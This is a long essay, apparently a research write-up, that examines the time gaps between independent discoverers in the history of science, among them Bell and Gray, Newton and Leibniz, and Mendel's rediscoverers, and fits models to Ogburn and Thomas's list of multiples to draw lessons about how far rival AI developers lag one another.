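# How far apart in time independent discoverers fell, and what the gaps suggest about lags between rival AI developers

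## Independent discoveries and the question of timing

A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Priestley and Scheele each discovered oxygen. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word both for nearly simultaneous discoveries and for those in which a scientist unknowingly repeated someone else's work from years before. The first-to-second gap, or simply the gap, is the time between the first independent discoverer and the second. When more than two people made the discovery, the first-to-last span is the time between the first of them and the last.

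For more than a century, scholars have collected cases of independent discovery, known as multiples, mostly to argue about whether discoveries are inevitable. The dates of these discoveries may also suggest how long the leader among companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would have a new ability before a rival did.

### From hours to decades

On 14 February 1876 the United States Patent Office received, within hours of each other, two descriptions of a device for sending speech along a wire. In both designs, sound moved a wire dipped in liquid, which changed the circuit's resistance and so varied the current. Alexander Graham Bell, a 29-year-old teacher of the deaf and amateur inventor, filed a patent application. Elisha Gray, a 41-year-old professional inventor with almost a decade of electrical patents, filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention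 he meant to develop and patent later. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) puts Gray's filing a few hours after Bell's, but the order is disputed. The Delaware Gazette reports that the office recorded Bell's application as the day's fifth filing and Gray's caveat as the 39th, but that historical evidence suggests Gray's arrived several hours before Bell's.

The coincidence looks less strange given that Gray and Bell had both set out to improve the telegraph, not to build a telephone. In 1872 the telegraph company Western Union adopted a system that sent two messages at once along one wire, and an inventor who could send many more stood to become rich. Both men tried to do it by giving each message its own musical pitch. A wire that could carry many pitches together might also carry a voice, and in January 1875 Gray concluded that a fairly simple device could transmit one. Bell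 had come to the same view by that summer. Measured by when each reached that conclusion, Gray was clearly first, with a gap of about half a year.

Bell and Gray also knew of each other's work. Gray showed his apparatus to telegraph experts in Washington, New York and Boston in May 1874. Bell heard of Gray's work late that spring and immediately sped up his own, and by the second half of 1875, according to Hounshell, each man suspected the other of spying. Bell added the passage about a wire in liquid to his draft application as an afterthought, and people have speculated ever since about how and when it got into the final text. This well-known near-tie is therefore "independent" only in a loose sense, since each man reached the device by his own route but knew that a rival was close.

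Gregor Mendel's work on heredity lies at the other extreme. Mendel reported his breeding experiments in 1865, but biologists did not take them up. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each arrived at the same principles within a few weeks of one another. The gap between the first and second discoveries is 35 years, and the span from first to last is barely longer. The usual explanation is that Mendel had published somewhere obscure. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917), in *The Superorganic*, thought it more likely that biologists had seen the paper, and that some had even read it, without being able to understand its significance.

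Mathematics has long gaps too. The branching process models a family line in which each member has a random number of offspring. *Re-inventing Willis*, a study of results that scientists keep rediscovering, dates it to Bienaymé and Cournot in 1845–47 and then to Galton and Watson in 1873–75. Biologists, engineers and physicists kept re-inventing it into the 1940s. Galton and Watson came a little under thirty years after Bienaymé and Cournot, and the full series of discoveries spans about a century.

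### Who collected multiples, and what for

The observation that discoveries come in multiples is very old. Merton traced its main ingredients back some 350 years to Francis Bacon and named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many who had come upon it since. He took these repeated rediscoveries as confirmation of the idea. It irritated him that people kept noticing multiples and drawing up short lists of them without taking the idea any further.

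Kroeber used independent discoveries to argue against the biological theories of his day. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and their followers had argued that people inherit mental ability, and concluded that heredity drives civilization. Kroeber agreed that ability is inherited but rejected their conclusion. He argued that large groups of people contain much the same share of able individuals in every age, so ability cannot explain why one age invents what another does not. He concluded that the content of an invention has to come from the civilization around the inventor. As proof, he listed cases in which two people with different ancestors but a shared stock of knowledge produced the same thing at the same time, including the telephone, the prediction of Neptune and the liquefaction of oxygen.

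Close timing helped this argument because it made chance look implausible. It also led Kroeber to claim how soon others would have made the same discoveries. He wrote that if the three rediscoverers of Mendel had never had the idea, others would have announced it within another year. If both Darwin and Wallace had died before publishing, he thought others would have done the work "immediately, as history reckons time". These claims are weakly supported. Kroeber inferred them from how close together the known discoverers fell, but he named nobody who was about to come next, and an interval that a historian would call immediate could still be several years.

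Five years later the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas published a much longer list, of 148 cases. They took it, as *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) quotes them, from histories of sciences ranging from astronomy to psychology, and of "practical mechanical invention". According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, though nobody can know those preconditions in advance, and that inventions do not depend on any single inventor. The list was meant to support Ogburn's wider theory, which Floyd Allport set out in a 1924 review, *Social Change*. Ogburn argued that human culture has changed far faster than human biology, so it must follow laws of its own, one of which is that existing culture supplies the materials for the next invention. Ogburn and Thomas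 printed a year beside most of the names, but they said that they were not concerned with questions of priority.

Merton and Elinor Barber collected 264 cases, which he reported on in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. By then the argument had split into two camps, one crediting great individuals and the other social conditions. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's description of it as a "mock battle" that had gone on for more than three centuries. His own hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once need special explanation. He still left room for genius. In his view, other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of them to do it.

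Merton did not say how long "eventually" might be. His 1963 paper lists eight reasons for studying multiples, including what they reveal about how scientists behave under the stress of being forestalled, but measuring how long the second discoverer took is not among them. He came closest in a discussion of research funding. Officials worried that paying several teams to attack the same problem was wasteful, since one of them would solve it anyway. Merton replied that records of multiples show who succeeded but seldom how many others were trying. Nobody therefore knows how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If officials fund only one team, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, "at least during a given interval".

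Research on independent discoveries still focuses on whether they were inevitable. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim on citation records covering more than 40 million journal articles. They treated influential papers as versions of one discovery if later researchers cited them in place of the same earlier paper. This method can count a discovery's versions without years of searching by hand. It does not establish that the scientists were unaware of each other, and Li, Lin and Wu did not examine how far apart in time the discoveries were.

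### Why the size of the gap matters

Suppose that two sciences each produce a hundred discoveries, and that a second person independently makes every one of them, after a month in one science and after thirty years in the other. Every discovery would be a multiple in Merton's sense, so a count of multiples would be the same for both sciences. But the length of the delay makes an enormous difference to the first discoverer and to everybody else.

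The gap between a first discovery at date $t_1$ and a second at $t_2$ is $t_2 - t_1$. If the second discoverer really did work independently, this is how much longer the world would have waited for the discovery had the first discoverer never lived. It is also the longest time the first discoverer could have had the discovery alone. A first discoverer therefore changes little and gains little by being first when the gap is short, but a long gap may leave one person or team holding something for years that nobody else has.

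Both readings need some care. Bell and Gray submitted their ideas for the telephone hours apart, but that does not mean Gray's would have gone into use within hours of Bell's, or within a year. Gray's attorney told Gray's financial backer that a full application filed the next day could still contest Bell's patent, but advised against filing one. The backer agreed, and Gray dropped the matter. Four months earlier, Gray had written that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". Without Bell, a description of the telephone would still have reached the Patent Office on the same day, but it would have come from a man who preferred to work on telegraphs.

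Mendel's case presents the opposite problem. He was 35 years ahead and gained nothing by it, and since biologists ignored his paper, the science of 1900 might have looked much the same without him. A long gap gives the first discoverer an opportunity, which he may waste or not want. By Kroeber's account, Darwin had the idea of natural selection, one of the most important in biology, in 1838. He held it back for twenty years because he expected hostility, and published only after Wallace's paper prompted him to. The gap between the two men is therefore zero by date of publication but two decades by date of conception.

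### The question for AI

The lag between rival AI developers is the time a follower takes to match an important capability the leader already has. If lags are short, no developer is the only one with a capability for long, and stopping or slowing the leader would delay the capability only briefly. If lags are long, a single company might have sole use of a very powerful system for some years, and its choices would matter much more.

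The history of independent discovery is a reasonable place to look for evidence about lags between AI developers. Developers who draw on the same published research and pursue similar goals are somewhat like Gray and Bell, who came from different professions but both reached the telephone while looking for a way to send many messages along one wire. The historical record also covers centuries and many kinds of work, and we know how most of its cases ended, while the AI industry alone provides only a short run of examples from a few firms.

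Gaps between independent discoverers are still limited evidence about lags between rival AI developers. A gap ends with an independent arrival, in which the second team succeeds knowing nothing of the first. A lag can also end with an informed arrival, in which the follower knows only that the leader succeeded, or a copied arrival, in which the follower uses the leader's methods or outputs. Even knowing only that the leader succeeded can help a lot, because it shows that the problem has a solution and is worth the money. Either kind of arrival could make lags shorter than the gaps of the past. Lags could also be longer, given Merton's point about numbers, because if only a handful of organizations can afford to attempt something, there may be nobody close behind. A rival may also be able to follow but decide, as Gray did, that the result is not worth having.

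Lists of independent discoveries are likely to be short of long gaps, for reasons unrelated to how quickly the second team would have got there. *The physicists philosophy of physics* observes, in discussing Merton, that an idea gets a second independent proposer when news of the first does not travel fast enough. Where the news did travel, a rival who might have needed another ten years usually heard it and stopped, leaving no second date to record. Kroeber also had a motive to choose short gaps, since discoveries made hours apart supported his argument far better than discoveries made thirty years apart.

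## Choosing which events to date

Newton worked out the main methods of calculus in 1665 and 1666, and wrote them up in October 1666 in a tract that he kept private. Leibniz reached his own version in Paris in the autumn of 1675. Going by their private papers, Newton was first by nine or ten years. But Leibniz published first, in October 1684. Newton put some of the ideas into the *Principia* of 1687 in geometrical form, let John Wallis print an account of his notation in 1693, and published a full treatise only in 1704. The gap between their publications is three, nine or twenty years, depending on which of Newton's a historian accepts as calculus.

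These figures differ because they are based on different events, and none of them is a mistake. Anyone who measures a gap has to choose an event, a pair of discoverers, and a standard for judging whether their results are independent and whether they are the same. It is safer to make these choices before looking up the dates, because afterwards it is easy to justify the event that gives the expected answer.

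### Which event counts

The earliest event to date is the first idea, which suits someone who wants to know how soon a second person would have thought of the same thing. The evidence for this date is usually poor, because few people write an idea down on the day they have it, and those who recall the day later often have a reason to recall an early one. *The “Rediscovery” of Mendel’s Work* (Moore, 2001) describes de Vries and Correns as opponents in a priority dispute. It reports that de Vries claimed from 1900 onwards to have found the laws of heredity in 1896, and that Correns dated his own discovery to October 1899. Darwin's idea is unusually easy to date because he kept notebooks. It came to him when he read Malthus on population, which he began on 28 September 1838.

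The next event is the working result, such as a proof that holds, an experiment that produces the effect, or a machine that runs. This is the best event for measuring how long only the first discoverer had a new ability. It also most closely matches the case of AI developers, who may run a system internally well before they release it.

A discovery can be hard to date because it can take weeks or years. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn discusses this problem in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing when it should not have, and spent seven weeks finding out why. Kuhn said only that X-rays emerged between 8 November and 28 December 1895, and he thought it arbitrary to pick one date within limits of this kind.

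That is a reason to record a range of dates for each discovery. Suppose the first discovery happened some time between $a_1$ and $b_1$, and the second between $a_2$ and $b_2$. The gap is then at least $a_2 - b_1$ and at most $b_2 - a_1$. Röntgen's range is 50 days wide, which would hardly matter if a rival had been ten years behind him, but is too wide to support a claim that a rival was two weeks behind.

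A dated private record shows that someone had the result by that date. Darwin wrote a short sketch of natural selection in 1842 and a much longer essay in 1844, which he asked his wife to publish if he died. Either is better evidence than memory, and a record held by someone else is better still, because the author can't improve it afterwards. In 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier left a sealed note with the Secretary of the French Academy, recording his view that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. He had not yet identified which part, so the note is not evidence that he had discovered oxygen by then.

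Dates of submission to a journal or patent office are precise, as with Bell and Gray. But people often submit because of a rival. The letters and papers of Mendel, de Vries and colleagues, translated in *The Birth of Genetics* (1950), show this for heredity. Correns had decided that he need not publish a preliminary note to secure his priority. Then de Vries's paper reached him on 21 April 1900, and he signed his own the next day. De Vries had submitted a longer German paper on 14 March, so the two submissions are 39 days apart. That gap reflects how long de Vries's work took to reach print and then Correns, so it is almost no guide to how far apart the two men were in their research.

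The publication date is the easiest to find, and it is the right one for asking when other people could use a discovery. The delay between the work and its publication depends on temperament and circumstance. Mendel finished his pea experiments in 1863, lectured on them on 8 February and 8 March 1865, and published them in 1866, while Newton waited decades. Publication dates can also coincide by arrangement. Alfred Russel Wallace wrote his essay on natural selection in February 1858 and posted it to Darwin, who received it in June. Darwin's friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker then arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear both men's work on 1 July. Measured by that date, the gap between the two men is zero, but Wallace wrote his essay nearly sixteen years after Darwin's 1842 sketch.

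The last event is public notice. Merton observed that scientists sometimes publish a discovery that nobody takes up, so someone has to make it again before it becomes part of the science. Public notice ends the disclosure delay, the time until rivals learn of a discovery and can no longer make it independently. It is hard to date for a whole field. Moore counts more than 100 people and libraries that received Mendel's paper, and Mielewczik, Moll-Mielewczik and colleagues (2022), in *Some Oddities on the Early Origins and Inspirations of Mendel's Experiments*, found that a botanist criticized it in print in 1869, though the paper is famous for having gone unnoticed until 1900. For measuring a gap, the relevant date is when the particular rival learned of the work, which may be long before or after everyone else did.

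Researchers should date the same event for both discoverers, whichever event they choose. The gap between Newton's tract of 1666 and Leibniz's publication of 1684 is eighteen years, but Leibniz had calculus for half of that time without publishing it.

### Which two discoverers

Mendel gave his first lecture 35 years before de Vries's presentation in Paris on 26 March 1900. The three botanists of 1900 were weeks or months apart. Correns signed his paper 27 days after that presentation. Tschermak finished at least two months after de Vries submitted, because his postscript refers to Correns's paper as just published, and Correns was still correcting proofs on 16 May.

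Only the 35-year interval is a gap between the first discovery and the second. The short intervals, if the work was independent, show how crowded the field had become by 1900. Kroeber used these short intervals to guess how soon others would have followed.

A researcher who always takes the closest pair will also create a false trend. Four discoverers have three successive intervals between them, and ten have nine, so the smallest interval tends to shrink as the number of discoverers grows. The measured gaps would therefore get shorter as science employed more people, even if the time between the first and second discoveries stayed the same.

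The gap also depends on whether forgotten predecessors count. In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, described natural selection in the appendix to a book on timber for ships. If Matthew counts as a discoverer, the gap by publication is 27 years instead of zero. The table shows how much the gap changes in these cases.

| Case | Event | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Private papers | Newton, 1666 | Leibniz, 1675 | 9 years |
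| Calculus | Full published account | Leibniz, 1684 | Newton, 1704 | 20 years |
| Natural selection | First idea | Darwin, 1838 | Wallace, 1858 | 19 years |
| Natural selection | First written account | Darwin, 1842 | Wallace, 1858 | Nearly 16 years |
| Natural selection | Public presentation | Darwin and Wallace, 1 July 1858 | Same occasion | Zero |
| Heredity | Public presentation | Mendel, February 1865 | De Vries, March 1900 | 35 years |
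| Heredity, 1900 only | Submission | De Vries, 14 March | Correns, 22 April | 39 days |

### Whether the second discoverer was independent

The best evidence of independence is a dated record from before the second discoverer saw the first one's work. Leibniz's manuscripts meet this standard reasonably well. Newton's two letters to him about mathematics date from 1676, and Leibniz read one of Newton's unpublished treatises in London that October. By then he had been using his own notation for about a year. Wallace also meets the standard, because Darwin had told him in 1857 that he was working on how species differ, but not what his answer was.

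Without such a record, the researcher has to ask whether the second person had access to the first result, and whether the later work shows signs of it. The evidence on both points raises doubts about de Vries's independence. He later wrote that he had learned of Mendel's papers from a bibliography published in 1892, some years after it appeared. Moore points out that until 1900 de Vries called traits active or latent, then switched abruptly to Mendel's words, dominant and recessive. In 1897 he described the offspring of one cross as two thirds hairy and one third smooth, but by 1900 he was giving Mendel's ratio, three quarters and one quarter. He had counted 99 hairy plants and 54 smooth ones, which is closer to two to one.

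De Vries had plenty of his own results. His paper of March 1900 lists eleven crosses in which 22 to 28 per cent of the offspring showed the recessive trait. Historians disagree about whether he understood these results before he read Mendel. Zevenhuizen, in *The Hereditary Statistics of Hugo de Vries* (1998), reports that only a minority have found evidence for his claim that he did.

The other two, Correns and Tschermak, are not much safer. Correns said that he had found the explanation several weeks before reading Mendel, but *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth* (2022) reports that he came across Mendel's paper in 1896. He may have read it then without seeing its significance. Simunek, Hossfeld and Wissemann (2011), in *'Rediscovery' revised*, note that historians have dropped Tschermak from the list of rediscoverers. Moore complains that Tschermak reported a ratio of about three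 to one but never explained why it should appear.

If all three men drew on Mendel, nobody is known to have made the discovery independently after him. The correct entry would then be "more than 35 years", because no independent second discoverer had appeared by the time Mendel's paper became famous.

### Whether the two results are the same

Two people seldom discover exactly the same thing. The practical solution is to define in one sentence what a person must have done to count as a discoverer, and to apply that definition to everyone. The discovery of oxygen shows how much the dates depend on the definition.

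If the event is preparing a fairly pure sample of oxygen, the gap is roughly two years. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele had done it by about 1772, and Joseph Priestley did it in 1774. Kuhn sets Scheele aside because Scheele published too late to influence anyone. That is reasonable in a history of chemistry, but a study of how long one person was ahead of another has to include him.

Under a stricter definition, discovering oxygen means explaining burning as a combination with it. Lavoisier did this from 1777, while Scheele and Priestley both continued to explain combustion by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. This definition leaves only one discoverer, so the gap exists only under the earlier, looser definition. If the definition is loosened further to include having oxygen-enriched air in a vessel without knowing it, the gap may be a matter of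 months, because several chemists of the early 1770s must have done that. Kuhn points out that this standard, applied consistently, would credit everyone who ever bottled air.

The sentence defining a discovery should describe what made it valuable for the question at hand. Having a sample of oxygen and knowing that it was unusual is enough for a study of what people could do with the gas, but a study of the reform of chemistry has to date the theory of burning.

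The date for heredity also depends on what counts as the discovery. Gliboff (2015), in *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics*, lists plant breeders, several of them earlier than Mendel, who crossed two varieties, got uniform offspring, and saw the parents' traits reappear in the next generation. If that counts, Mendel was not first. Moore argues that Mendel never stated the laws that bear his name, which would make Correns or de Vries the first discoverer. This seems too strict. Mendel told the botanist Carl Nägeli in a letter of 1867 that the parental traits separate completely in the offspring of hybrids, and that of every four plants, on average, one has one parent's trait, one has the other's, and two are hybrids again. Correns wrote in 1900 that Mendel had given exactly the same explanation as his own, as far as anyone could in 1866. A definition that requires both the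 ratio and an explanation in terms of egg and pollen cells includes Mendel but excludes the earlier breeders.

Energy conservation is a hard case because its pioneers may not have discovered the same thing or worked independently. In 1959 Kuhn named twelve who, by his account, had grasped essential parts of the idea, but any two of them may have grasped different parts. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a 2026 history of science conference, raises the number to twenty and reports that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. These links don't prove copying, but they mean a researcher has to check each pair separately before recording it as independent.

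### A rule for recording a case

1. Write the sentence that defines the discovery before looking up any dates.
2. For each discoverer, write down the dates of the working result, the earliest surviving record, submission and publication. Note separately when each later discoverer learned of the earlier work.
3. Give every date as an earliest and a latest possible day. If only the year is known, use the whole year. Two discoveries listed one year apart may be a day apart or nearly two years apart. Check years taken from older lists against the original work, since the 1922 list contains errors.
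4. Take the first two discoverers who meet the definition independently, and measure from working result to working result. If that is impossible, use the earliest records. Report the gap by publication next to it, never mixed with it.
5. Mark each later arrival as independent, informed, copied or doubtful, and say on what evidence. Run the analysis with and without the doubtful ones.
6. Exclude a later discoverer who copied, who knew of the earlier success, or who found something else. Keep the first discoverer in the data, with a note that no independent second had appeared by the date the work became known. Do not drop a case merely because its dates are vague.

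Mendel reached his working result on heredity between the end of his experiments in 1863 and his lecture of 8 February 1865. De Vries reached his between 1896, if his own claim is true, and 14 March 1900. The gap is therefore between about 31 and 37 years, with de Vries marked as doubtful. If de Vries, Correns and Tschermak are all excluded, the entry becomes "at least 35 years".

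## Working out the distribution of gaps

Estimating how long second discoverers usually take requires many cases. Ogburn and Thomas collected 148, most of them with dates, and Ogburn reprinted the list in his 1922 book *Social Change*. They did not calculate the gaps, so the figures below are a new calculation from the dates they printed.

Each gap is the number of years between the first and second discoverers, using the earliest year printed for each. Names joined by a hyphen, such as Kirchhoff-Bunsen, count as one discoverer. Entries with fewer than two dated discoverers are excluded.

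| Entry | Years printed | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner ring of Saturn | Bond 1850, Dawes 1850 | 1850 − 1850 | 0 years |
| Trolley car | Van Depoele 1884–85, Sprague 1888, Siemens 1881, Daft 1883 | 1883 − 1881 | 2 years |
| Laryngoscope | Babington 1829, Liston 1837, Garcia 1855 | 1837 − 1829 | 8 years |
| Theorem on the hexagon | Pascal 1639, Maclaurin 1719–20, Bessel 1820 | 1719 − 1639 | 80 years |
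| Latent heat | Black 1762, De Luc and Wilcke undated | Only one date | Dropped |

Nineteen entries drop out this way, which leaves 129. One of those needed a judgment because Ogburn and Thomas dated Boyle and Hooke's air gun only as "prior to 1659". The calculation uses 1659, which is nine years after von Guericke's.

| Gap | Cases | Share of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | 48 | 37% |
| 1–2 years | 15 | 12% |
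| 3–5 years | 19 | 15% |
| 6–10 years | 16 | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 17 | 13% |
| 21–50 years | 8 | 6% |
| More than 50 years | 6 | 5% |

The median gap is three years. Almost half of the gaps (63) are two years or less, 82 are five years or less, and 98 are ten years or less. The other 31 are longer than ten years, and about one gap in ten is 23 years or longer.

The mean is 9.7 years, more than three times the median, because the six longest gaps account for 43% of the total years. Without them, the mean would be 5.8 years. An "average gap" from a list like this is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies whether it is the mean or the median.

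The median gap is still 3 years when measured to the last discoverer instead of the second, because most entries have only two dated discoverers. But the number of cases beyond ten years rises from 31 to 39. The pendulum clock, for example, has a gap of 7 years between Bürgi and Galileo and a span of 81 years from Bürgi to Huygens.

### Why a single rate does not fit

The simplest model of a gap assumes a constant arrival rate. Every year, the chance that a second team makes the discovery is the same, given that none has yet. Gaps then follow an exponential distribution. If $m$ is the median gap, the probability that a gap $T$ lasts longer than $t$ years is

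$$P(T>t)=2^{-t/m}.$$

With a median of 3 years, the model gives a $2^{-10/3}$, or about 10%, chance of a gap longer than ten years. The actual share is 24%. The fit is much worse for the longest gaps: under the model, a gap of more than fifty years has a 1 in 100,000 chance, but six of the 129 cases have one.

A constant rate would also produce too few near-ties. With a 3-year median, it would put about 11% of pairs in the same calendar year, but the actual share is 37%. A slower rate would produce more long gaps but even fewer ties, so no single rate can fit both the short gaps and the long ones.

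The table compares the actual counts with three models. The first assumes a constant rate with a median gap of 3 years, and the second assumes a constant rate with a mean gap of 9.7 years. The third is a mixture in which 40% of cases have an average gap of three months and 60% have an average gap of twelve years. All three allow for Ogburn and Thomas's dates being printed in whole years, which slightly lowers the expected number of long gaps.

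| Gap | Actual cases | One rate, median 3 years | One rate, mean 9.7 years | Two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 48 | 14 | 6 | 42 |
| Two years or less | 63 | 56 | 29 | 66 |
| Five years or less | 82 | 93 | 56 | 80 |
| More than ten years | 31 | 11 | 44 | 32 |
| More than fifty years | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture fits well up to a few decades, partly because it has more numbers to adjust. Other combinations of values would fit about as well as the one used here (40%, three months, twelve years). But the mixture produces only one gap of more than fifty years, so the longest cases probably need a third explanation.

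The difference between these models matters to someone waiting for a second discoverer. Under a constant rate, the time already waited doesn't affect how much longer the wait is likely to last. If half of all gaps end within three years, half of those that have already lasted ten years should end within three more. In the data, half of the gaps that passed ten years lasted at least nine more, so a long wait was evidence that the case was a slow one.

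### What might produce the mixture

Some near-ties clearly happened because a new instrument or result made a discovery possible for everyone at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas dated several claims to have invented the telescope to 1608, and four men's discovery of sunspots to 1611. Within a few years of the telescope's invention, several astronomers could point one at the Sun and see the spots. In such cases, the gap reflects only the difference in how quickly the discoverers got to work.

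The longest gaps look quite different. All six are in mathematics or astronomy:

- A method of calculating logarithms (Briggs 1624, Flower 1771): 147 years
- The parallel angle in geometry (Saccheri 1733, Lobachevsky 1840): 107 years
- The motion of light within the Earth's orbit (Bradley 1728, Delambre 1821): 93 years
- The theorem on the hexagon (Pascal 1639, Maclaurin 1719): 80 years
- Decimal fractions (Rudolff 1530, Stevin 1585): 55 years
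- The law of quadratic reciprocity (Euler 1737, Gauss 1788): 51 years

Probably few people were interested in Saccheri's problem for most of those 107 years, since it is hard to believe that mathematicians kept trying to find his result and narrowly failing. *What’s in a name?*, a paper about a rediscovered concept in protein science, treats rediscovery after years or decades as a special case that shared knowledge alone does not explain. It follows an earlier suggestion that such "premature" discoveries belong with a wider group of discoveries that scientists were slow to recognize or use.

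Ogburn had noticed something similar. In a footnote to the list in *Social Change*, he wrote that most of the cases with widely different dates "have special explanations", and gave Mendel and the discovery of phosphorus as examples. Hennig Brand made phosphorus in 1669 and kept the method secret. Robert Boyle made it in 1680 after hearing that it came from something belonging to the human body, so his discovery was informed by a strong hint about where to start.

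If the distribution is a mixture, different fields should have different gaps, and to some extent they do. The mathematical section of the list has 25 usable entries, with a median gap of 3 years. Eight of those gaps exceed ten years, and five exceed fifty. The runs of electrical and practical inventions, which include the telegraph, the dynamo, the sewing machine and the typewriter, also have 25 usable entries, with a median gap of 2 years. Only three of those gaps exceed ten years, and the longest is 23.

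With so few cases, the difference between eight and three could easily be chance. The difference in gaps of more than fifty years, five against none, is more convincing. It also makes sense, because many inventors are likely to be working on a device that people would pay for, while a theorem may interest nobody for a century.

The same pattern could appear without a mixture if every discovery began with a high arrival rate that fell over the years, as researchers gave up or moved on to other problems. The way people collect multiples could also contribute, because a historian is more likely to notice a tie than two discoveries made eight years apart, and news of the first discovery keeps some long gaps out of the record. The dates alone cannot separate these explanations, but all of them count against using one constant rate.

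### How far the errors could move the result

Some of the printed dates are wrong. Ogburn and Thomas credited Humphry Davy with solving the problem of respiration in 1777, a year before he was born. They dated the structure theory of chemistry to 1888 for all three of its discoverers, but Kekulé and Couper published it in 1858. Neither mistake changes the gap, because four other names are listed with the date 1777 for respiration, and structure theory is a tie under either date. The second error would matter in a comparison of different periods, because it puts the case thirty years too late.

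Other errors do change the gap. Ogburn and Thomas list Giambattista della Porta and Pictet as both concentrating cold with a concave mirror in 1780–91, but Porta died in 1615, so this supposed tie is a gap of at least 165 years. In the same list, they date his claim to the telescope to 1558. They date the operation for aneurysms to 1772 for Dominique Anel and 1775 for John Hunter, but Anel operated in 1710 and Hunter in 1785, so the gap is 75 years instead of three. They date Lorenz Oken's theory of the skull to 1776, three years before his birth. He published it in 1807, which lengthens that gap from 14 years to 17.

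Correcting these three entries leaves the median at 3 years. The number of gaps beyond ten years rises from 31 to 33, and the number beyond fifty rises from six to eight. The mean increases from 9.7 years to at least 11.6. Two bad entries out of 129 can move the mean by almost a fifth, which is a good reason to rely on the median and the counts in each range.

Ogburn and Thomas put question marks beside dates they doubted, and beside people whose contribution may not have matched the others'. Removing every discoverer with a question mark leaves 120 usable entries and lowers the median gap to 2 years. Of these gaps, 25 (21%) are longer than ten years, and four are longer than fifty. For decimal fractions, removing one doubtful name, Rudolff, cuts the gap from 55 years to seven, from Stevin in 1585 to Bürgi in 1592.

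The dates also refer to different kinds of event. Ogburn and Thomas dated Newton's law of inverse squares to 1666, when he was working privately, but dated Darwin's theory to its public presentation in 1858. Their list shows ties for natural selection and oxygen, and a five-year gap for calculus. All three listed gaps are shorter than those between the discoverers' working results or earliest records. Three famous examples cannot show that the list understates gaps in general, but they are a reason to suspect it.

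Many entries also overlap. Three entries deal with the conservation of energy, the mechanical equivalent of heat and the dissipation of energy, and several people appear in more than one of them. Clairaut, Euler and D'Alembert tie twice, in 1747 and 1752. The 129 cases therefore contain less information than 129 unrelated discoveries would.

Many of the recorded gaps would have to be wrong to change the general result. For the true median to be more than five years, at least 18 of the 82 gaps recorded as five years or less would have to be longer. For the share of gaps over ten years to fall to the 10% that a constant rate predicts, about 18 of the 31 recorded would have to be ten years or less. Errors on that scale are possible, but they would have to be mostly in one direction.

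The exact median is less certain, and this list is not enough to tell whether it is 2 years or 3. If the 129 cases were a random sample of multiples, chance alone would leave the true median between about 1 and 4 years, and the share of gaps beyond ten years between about 17% and 31%. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. It is reasonable to conclude that the typical recorded gap is a few years and that roughly a fifth or a quarter of recorded gaps exceed ten.

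### Merton and Barber's larger collection

Merton's 1963 paper doesn't give the intervals between discoverers for Merton and Barber's 264 cases, which would otherwise be a natural check because there are about twice as many of them. According to Li and colleagues, the cases run from 1600 to 1950. The paper does report the share of multiples that led to a fight over priority, which was 92% for the 36 from before 1700, 72% for the eighteenth century, 74% for the first half of the nineteenth, 59% for the second half, and 33% for the first half of the twentieth.

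Merton suggested that scientists had become more aware that others were likely to make the same discovery. The early figure may also be very high because historians are more likely to know about a seventeenth-century multiple if somebody fought over it, since a quarrel produces letters, accusations and sworn dates. People also fight hardest when both discoverers are alive and the dates are close. If the oldest cases survived this way, the early part of any such collection will contain too many short gaps.

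Merton counted long gaps because he thought independent discoveries need not be close together on the calendar. *Revolutions in Chemistry* quotes him as arguing that two discoveries far apart in date may still be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time" if the societies in which they appeared had reached a similar state of knowledge. This is a sensible position for someone studying why discoveries happen, but it doesn't help measure how far one rival lags another, which is a matter of calendar time.

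Ogburn and Thomas took a similar view of long gaps but were stricter about content. They left out the circulation of the blood, which Cesalpino described in 1571 and Harvey in 1616, because the two men's contributions differed so widely. This removed a gap of 45 years. They probably excluded other long gaps for the same reason, because a later discoverer has had more time to produce a fuller version, which is easier to reject as a different discovery.

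### How often a second inventor appeared at all

Every case in these collections is there because a second discoverer turned up. Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that multiples can happen, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. A 3-year median therefore covers only discoveries that someone else also made, so it does not describe the wait after a typical discovery.

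Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, published in 2025 in his newsletter, Construction Physics, covers the roughly 190 inventions in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions that were made between 1800 and 1970. Potter left out earlier inventions because their records are less complete, and later ones because historians may not have written about them yet. For each invention, he looked for other people who had independently described it, seriously tried to build it, or succeeded.

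Potter found some kind of independent parallel effort for 105 of the 190 inventions (55%). For 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or nearly succeeded. The overall rate did not change much between 1800 and 1970, although successes and near-successes may have become less common in the twentieth century. He also found no clear difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

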